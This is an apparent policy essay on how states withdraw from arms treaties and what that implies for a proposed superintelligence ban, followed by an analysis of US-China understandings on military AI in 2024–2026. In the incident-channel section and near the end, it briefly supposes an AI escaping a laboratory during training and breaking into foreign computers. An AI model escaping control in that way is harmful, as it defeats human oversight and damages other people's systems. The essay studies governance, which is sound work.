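North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and accepted international inspections in 1992. The inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its nuclear material and asked to take samples at two waste sites. North Korea refused, according to the International Peace Institute (2010), and refused again when the International Atomic Energy Agency used, for the first time, its power to demand "special inspections". In March 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave, saying that a military exercise threatened it and that the inspectors lacked objectivity (Bunn and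 Timerbaev, 2005). In June, one day before the notice expired, it agreed with the United States to "suspend the effectuation" of its withdrawal.

On 10 January 2003, after American officials confronted it with evidence of secret uranium enrichment, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993. Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal* explains that the notice period was meant to give the Security Council time to deal with a dangerous withdrawal, but North Korea's announcement left the council only one day.

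According to PBS (2003), North Korea called its withdrawal "self-defense" and said it did not intend to produce nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute quotes a ruling-party commentary from March 2003 about avoiding "the miserable fate of Iraq". North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Lawyers and governments still disagree about whether North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was valid. A state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect, but neither the NPT nor the Vienna Convention lets it count the days already elapsed toward a later withdrawal. In April 2003 Japan considered North Korea still bound because it had not followed the proper procedure, according to Voice of America. The American Society of International Law was less sure, because the NPT requires a withdrawing state to give notice but does not expressly make notice a condition of withdrawal.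 Helfer states the general rule more strictly, writing that an attempt to withdraw has no effect if it does not meet the treaty's conditions, and the state remains a party. The disagreement is about whether notice is one of those conditions. In May 2026, during an NPT review conference, North Korea again declared that the treaty did not bind it (New Kerala's *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects UN Pressure* reprints the news agency report).

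North Korea used the withdrawal clause after cheating, not instead of it. Ford points out in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* that both of its withdrawal announcements came after others had caught it doing undeclared nuclear work. Membership had not stopped it from having a reactor and a plutonium separation plant, and it still had both when it left.

### The United States and missile defence

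The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Neither country could develop, test or deploy such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The idea was that a country without missile defences would not dare to strike first.

The Pentagon complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty while preparing for the United States to leave it. In October 2001 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld postponed several tests in which radars would have tracked missiles, because the tests might have violated the treaty. On 13 December President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. Two days later work began on silos for missile interceptors at Fort Greely, Alaska.

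In a statement that Finke quotes, Bush said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". The danger he described was mostly a future one, and the terrorists who had attacked the country that September had used airliners rather than missiles. A critic could fairly ask what extraordinary event justified withdrawal, but the treaty left that judgment to the United States alone.

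President Putin called the decision a mistake, though he said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which had not entered into force and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal. But the withdrawal gave the United States no sudden advantage. The United States installed its first interceptor at Fort Greely in July 2004, more than two years after leaving, and a few dozen interceptors could not have stopped Russia's thousands of warheads.

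President George W. Bush did not ask Congress for approval before withdrawing the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued him, and a federal court dismissed the case. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia in 2019, again without congressional approval. Galbraith (2018) describes American withdrawal from important agreements as easy in law and difficult in political practice. If the same were true of a ban on superintelligence, a president could legally release the armed forces and intelligence agencies from it without a vote in Congress.

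### Five countries leave the landmine convention

The 1997 landmine convention, which prohibits anti-personnel mines, has no supreme-interests test. A party may withdraw for any reason but must explain it in full. The withdrawal takes effect after six months. If the country is engaged in an armed conflict at that point, it remains bound until the conflict ends. The 1949 Geneva Conventions, which protect the victims of war, have a similar rule.

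On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. They said that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. On 1 April Finland, which has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, announced that it also planned to leave. Its chief of defence had raised the idea the previous November because Russia, which had never joined the convention, was using mines in Ukraine.

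Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland left on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. The Finnish parliament had approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, and the lower house in Poland by 413 to 15. All five states withdrew openly. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty, so it had to make or buy new ones. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, which suggests that the threat from Russia did not force governments to leave.

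Ukraine could not leave the Ottawa Convention on landmines because it was at war, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention's operation. The convention does not provide for suspension, and several other parties objected.

Under the mine ban treaty, a country at war cannot withdraw until the war ends. This rule should stop countries from dropping the ban just when mines would be most useful, but it also gave Finland and its neighbours a reason to leave early, because they could not have left during a war with Russia. A ban on superintelligence that was hard to leave in a crisis could have the same effect, with governments withdrawing as soon as they became suspicious of a rival.

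### Article XV: a right to leave?

The draft by Scher and colleagues keeps the supreme-interests wording in Article XV but requires 12 months' notice and no explanation. During the 12 months, the leaving state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous AI after it leaves. It must remove its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, it still faces Protective Actions, including military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

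This right lets a state leave the organisation but not the ban. At 2025 prices, a country with 100,000 H100s would have to give up about $3 billion worth of chips. South Korea would have to dismantle its most advanced chip factories. In exchange, a government would be free of foreign inspectors and limits on research. An intelligence agency might value that freedom, but it could not lawfully have kept a large data centre through the notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, but defend them by arguing that one departure might start a race.

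A government would most want to leave if it discovered that a rival was cheating, but withdrawing under Article XV would put it at a disadvantage. If Britain found evidence of a hidden project in another member state and gave notice, it would spend the next year dismantling its data centres while the other state carried on. It would do better to invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, under which any party may suspend its own obligations if another's serious breach radically changes the position of every party. Lawyers often give disarmament treaties as the example. Britain could then keep its chips, though it would have to persuade others that the breach was real.

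It is unclear what would happen if a withdrawing state refused to dismantle anything. Under Article XV, the state "shall cooperate", which, like the notice requirement in the NPT, could be read as a promise rather than a condition of withdrawal. The state might wait 12 months, keep its chips and claim to have left the treaty, though it would still be responsible for the breach. The drafters could prevent this by having withdrawal take effect only after inspectors have certified the dismantling.

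The threat of force also has a weaker legal basis after withdrawal. A state that has left the treaty is no longer bound by its promise not to treat a strike as provocative. States that attacked it would have to rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and many lawyers doubt that this right covers an attack on a laboratory that might finish its work years later. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after its withdrawal. The council's decisions bind every UN member, but it could not act against the United States or China without their consent.

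Article XV would therefore restrain South Korea or Britain much more than the United States or China, which nobody could force to ship their chips abroad. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods negotiators could add, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences, or mutual kill switches that would let Washington and Beijing permanently shut off each other's data centres. A kill switch would make withdrawal almost pointless. But it would also let China disable any American military data centre that had one, and in a crisis each government might fear that the other was about to use it.

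### Four months or twelve

Finke recommends a notice period of four months. He imagines a state outside the agreement that was far behind but obtains enough chips to train at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre. Members must be free to respond before it finishes, and the fastest such project has taken four months. By his calculation, four months is at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most are longer.

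Scher and colleagues chose a long withdrawal period to protect the states that remain, while Finke chose a short one to protect the state that leaves. His argument depends on outsiders being able to get the chips. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would recommend no withdrawal clause.

How much protection either notice period gives depends on how long a breakout would take. A state might lawfully use 100,000 H100s to run existing models, then keep the chips when it withdraws. At half their peak speed, they would perform about 10^20 operations a second and could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. That run would be a thousand times the ceiling in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Other governments would have nearly eight months' warning before the run ended if the notice period were four months, and nearly sixteen if it were twelve.

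Nobody knows whether a run of that size would produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might produce substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years. Rivals would have time to respond after either notice period if this took years, but if it took weeks, the outcome would depend on what they did before the notice ran out. Dismantling the chips would add more time than lengthening the notice, because the withdrawing state would have to replace them while the coalition restricted exports.

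A longer notice period does little to reduce the head start of the state that leaves first. If A gives notice on 1 March and B follows on 2 March, B is free one day after A, whether the period is four months or twelve. A longer period does give other states more time to change A's mind, and A's voters more time to change the government. Huikuri (2023) describes how this happened with the Paris climate agreement, which barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, the day after the election he lost. President Biden rejoined, and the United States was out for 107 days. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, so leaving took one year.

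North Korea's method would upset this balance. If A had suspended an earlier withdrawal notice with one day left, it could revive that notice and leave a day later, while B would have to serve the full notice period. A longer period would increase A's advantage. Article XV does not address suspended notices, but adding a sentence providing that they lapse would solve the problem.

### Leaving or cheating

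If members can leave a ban easily, each has to prepare for the others' departure, and those preparations would alarm the rest. If leaving is too hard, some governments may never join, and others may join and cheat. Finke warns that violations become more likely when an agreement leaves its members too little sovereignty, especially if they cannot switch off one another's chips.

The historical cases only partly support the idea that a hard exit leads to cheating. The Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention with three months' notice, but it stayed and cheated, probably because leaving would have drawn attention to a programme it could hide more easily as a member. North Korea also had an easy exit and used it only after others had found its secret work. The United States left the ABM Treaty openly, but it could hardly have hidden a large system of missile interceptors.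 In these cases, how well a government could hide the work seems to have mattered more than how hard it was to leave.

The terms for withdrawing from a ban on superintelligence will matter a great deal while training takes a very large data centre, because a government that wants to resume will find it hard to do so in secret. If better algorithms let an intelligence agency do the training with a few hundred chips, its government would have less reason to give notice.

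States might be more willing to accept a treaty that is hard to leave if it has a fixed term. The Washington naval treaty let nobody leave before the end of 1936, and Japan gave notice that it would leave on that date. Finke proposes a five-year agreement with a possible two-year extension, though he would allow withdrawal at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. He recognises that AI developers who did not expect a renewal would spend the last years preparing for the agreement to end. A defence ministry could do the same, without breaking any limit on training, by recruiting staff and building a data centre ready for the day the ban expired.

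## What the United States and China have agreed about military AI

A ban on superintelligence would probably fail without the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies and could best afford a secret programme. Neither government has agreed to limit what its own agencies may build, but since 2024 their presidents have reached several understandings about AI, two of which directly concern the armed forces.

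| Date | What the two sides announced | Form | What it limits | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Matching statements after a meeting | Use | Nobody |
| May 2026 | The governments will hold talks on AI | Separate remarks by officials | Nothing | Nothing to check |
| September 2026 | A dialogue, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Separate statements | Nothing | Each side sees only what the other reports |
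| November 2026 | People will take part in military decisions made with AI | A US official's television interview | Use | Nobody |

### Nuclear weapons in 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that people must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments published the agreement in separate accounts of the meeting and signed nothing. They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That is the closest they have come to a joint commitment on developing military AI, but neither government explained what it would rule out.

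The promise changed little for the United States, because its 2022 nuclear strategy already required human involvement in any decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. For China it was a new public commitment. The promise does not cover what happens before the decision, so an AI could still analyze radar data, warn of an attack and recommend a response, provided that a president gave the order. Other governments cannot check compliance, because nuclear powers closely guard the command procedures that would show it.

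### Beijing, May 2026

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, both governments were worried about what the newest AI models could do to computer networks. Carnegie Endowment (2026) supported putting AI on the agenda because models such as Claude Mythos had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades.

On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Such a protocol would target criminals and terrorists and would not restrict the National Security Agency or the Chinese army.

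The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Two days after its publication, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman confirmed that the presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials at first treated Mythos as American hype. Later they worried that American companies would keep such systems from China while Chinese networks remained exposed. Lee thinks this gives China a real reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication, but she also expects China to speed up its work on AI agents. Bessent took a similar position for the United States, calling it "of utmost importance"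 that the country keep its lead.

### The incident channel

The two sides discussed AI again during trade talks in September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported. They still agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) quotes these terms from Reuters.

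The two governments described the dialogue differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). China's statement called it an AI dialogue.

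The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, which could cause trouble for a ban. An American official could truthfully say that talks about ordinary chatbots were negotiations about super intelligence. Treaty drafters would have to define the term carefully or choose another.

On 10 November Bessent described the plans in more detail, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. None of this limits what an agency may build. A defence ministry could even decide that the testing methods did not apply to it, since it never releases its models to the public.

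The incident channel could still be useful if an AI escaped from a laboratory and began breaking into computers abroad, because a quick warning might stop the victims from treating the break-ins as a deliberate attack. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar arrangement in 1971, promising to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. But each already knew the other had nuclear weapons, whereas an agency that lost control of a secret AI would have to reveal the project to report the accident. It might prefer to wait and hope nobody noticed.

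Direct communication between the two militaries also depends on each side answering the other's calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### An agreement announced on television

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview he said the agreement covered "major military actions", and then that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would apply even to a single drone choosing a target, while the other two would apply only to "major" actions or operations,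 a term Bessent did not define.

No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account is also vaguer than Bessent's. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese Foreign Ministry did not mention any specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

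An oral promise can bind a state under international law. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court held Norway to that promise. Nobody disputed what the minister had said, but China has not publicly confirmed the military promise that Bessent described, so it could later deny making it.

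It is also unclear how much human involvement would be enough. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike. Even the stricter rule might mean little in practice. If an AI proposed 100 targets an hour, one officer reviewing them all would have 36 seconds for each.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also said that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. The army would lose some of that speed under a rule that required careful human judgement, but almost none if an officer could satisfy the rule by pressing a button.

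### What Washington will accept

Trump's public statements about AI rules are inconsistent. On the day he met Xi during the Shenzhen trip, he declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". He did not say what they would contain or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

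These positions are compatible if Trump objects to international institutions but is willing to bargain with Xi. He might then find the draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives Washington and Beijing a veto, easier to accept than a new world agency, but the draft's limits on development would be much harder for him. According to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" and wanted only "moderate regulations" that would not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent also insisted that the agreement with China would not affect the competition between the two countries.

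Meanwhile, the Pentagon is expanding its use of AI. Frudd reports that on 30 September Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgement in military AI, but Congress has not passed them.

In September 2026 the White House also signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord concerns how companies manage themselves, so it is weak evidence of what the government would accept for its own agencies. An auditor might examine a model that a company was training for the Pentagon, but would have no reason to keep examining it once it was on a classified network. The accord would not reassure China either, because China has no part in the audits.

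### What Beijing will accept

Chinese officials talk more readily about limits, but they have long distinguished between using a weapon and developing it. At a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in April 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but made clear that it did not mean a ban on developing them. It also defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would have restricted very little. To qualify, a weapon had to be, among other things, impossible to switch off once it had started, and few armies would want such a weapon. In September 2024 China declined to endorse a non-binding document on responsible military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, supported.

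Chinese military writers have also doubted that people can stay in charge. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania reported that some of them expected combat to become too fast for human minds to follow. If they are right, a commander who insisted on human approval would lose to one who did not, and either army might drop the rule early in a war. But these writers were giving their own views, and their predictions are nearly a decade old.

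Chinese distrust of American motives is another obstacle. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in other countries. A Chinese general could easily mistake an American proposal to cap computing power for another export control.

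### Two precedents from nuclear diplomacy

Those who welcome the talks think they could lead to firmer agreements. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) called the May dialogue a significant outcome that had received too little attention. An analysis from Fudan University called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Semafor found American politicians divided, though not strictly by party. Senator Andy Kim, a former diplomat, was open to a channel but wanted to see the details. Others thought talks could backfire.

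*Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) argues that fear of catastrophe can bring rivals to agree, as it did over nuclear weapons. The paper's other example, the Biological Weapons Convention, is a bad one for military programmes, because the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. Kritski and Almeida concede that neither Washington nor Beijing is prepared to slow down.

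The Cold War offers some support for the hopeful view. On 20 June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and less than seven weeks later they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But the hotline probably did not cause the treaty. The two countries had been negotiating about nuclear tests since 1958, and their fear after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped to produce both agreements.

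Sceptics could point to June 1998, when Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin promised that their countries would no longer aim nuclear missiles at each other. Nobody could verify this, and crews could have aimed the missiles again within minutes. The promise removed no missiles, and China has since built several hundred more warheads. The understanding of November 2026 is much more like this promise than like the test ban, which stopped an activity that other countries could detect.

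A promise about how AI is used would also do little to prevent the danger that a ban is meant to address. A Chinese army laboratory or the National Security Agency could train a superintelligence, use it only to advise officers, and comply with everything Bessent described. The system could escape during training, before there was any military operation for a human to approve.

Xi's wording could be more useful than Bessent's. If AI must "always" remain under human control, the rule applies in the laboratory as well as on the battlefield, and a state would break it by building a system nobody could control. But both governments could accept this principle and still disagree about whether a particular system was controllable, and a military laboratory would naturally claim that its own system was.

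Trump and Xi are likely to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could at least put the November promise in writing and define "major". China would find a signed statement harder to disown than an American television interview, but signing it would not require either country to close any laboratories.
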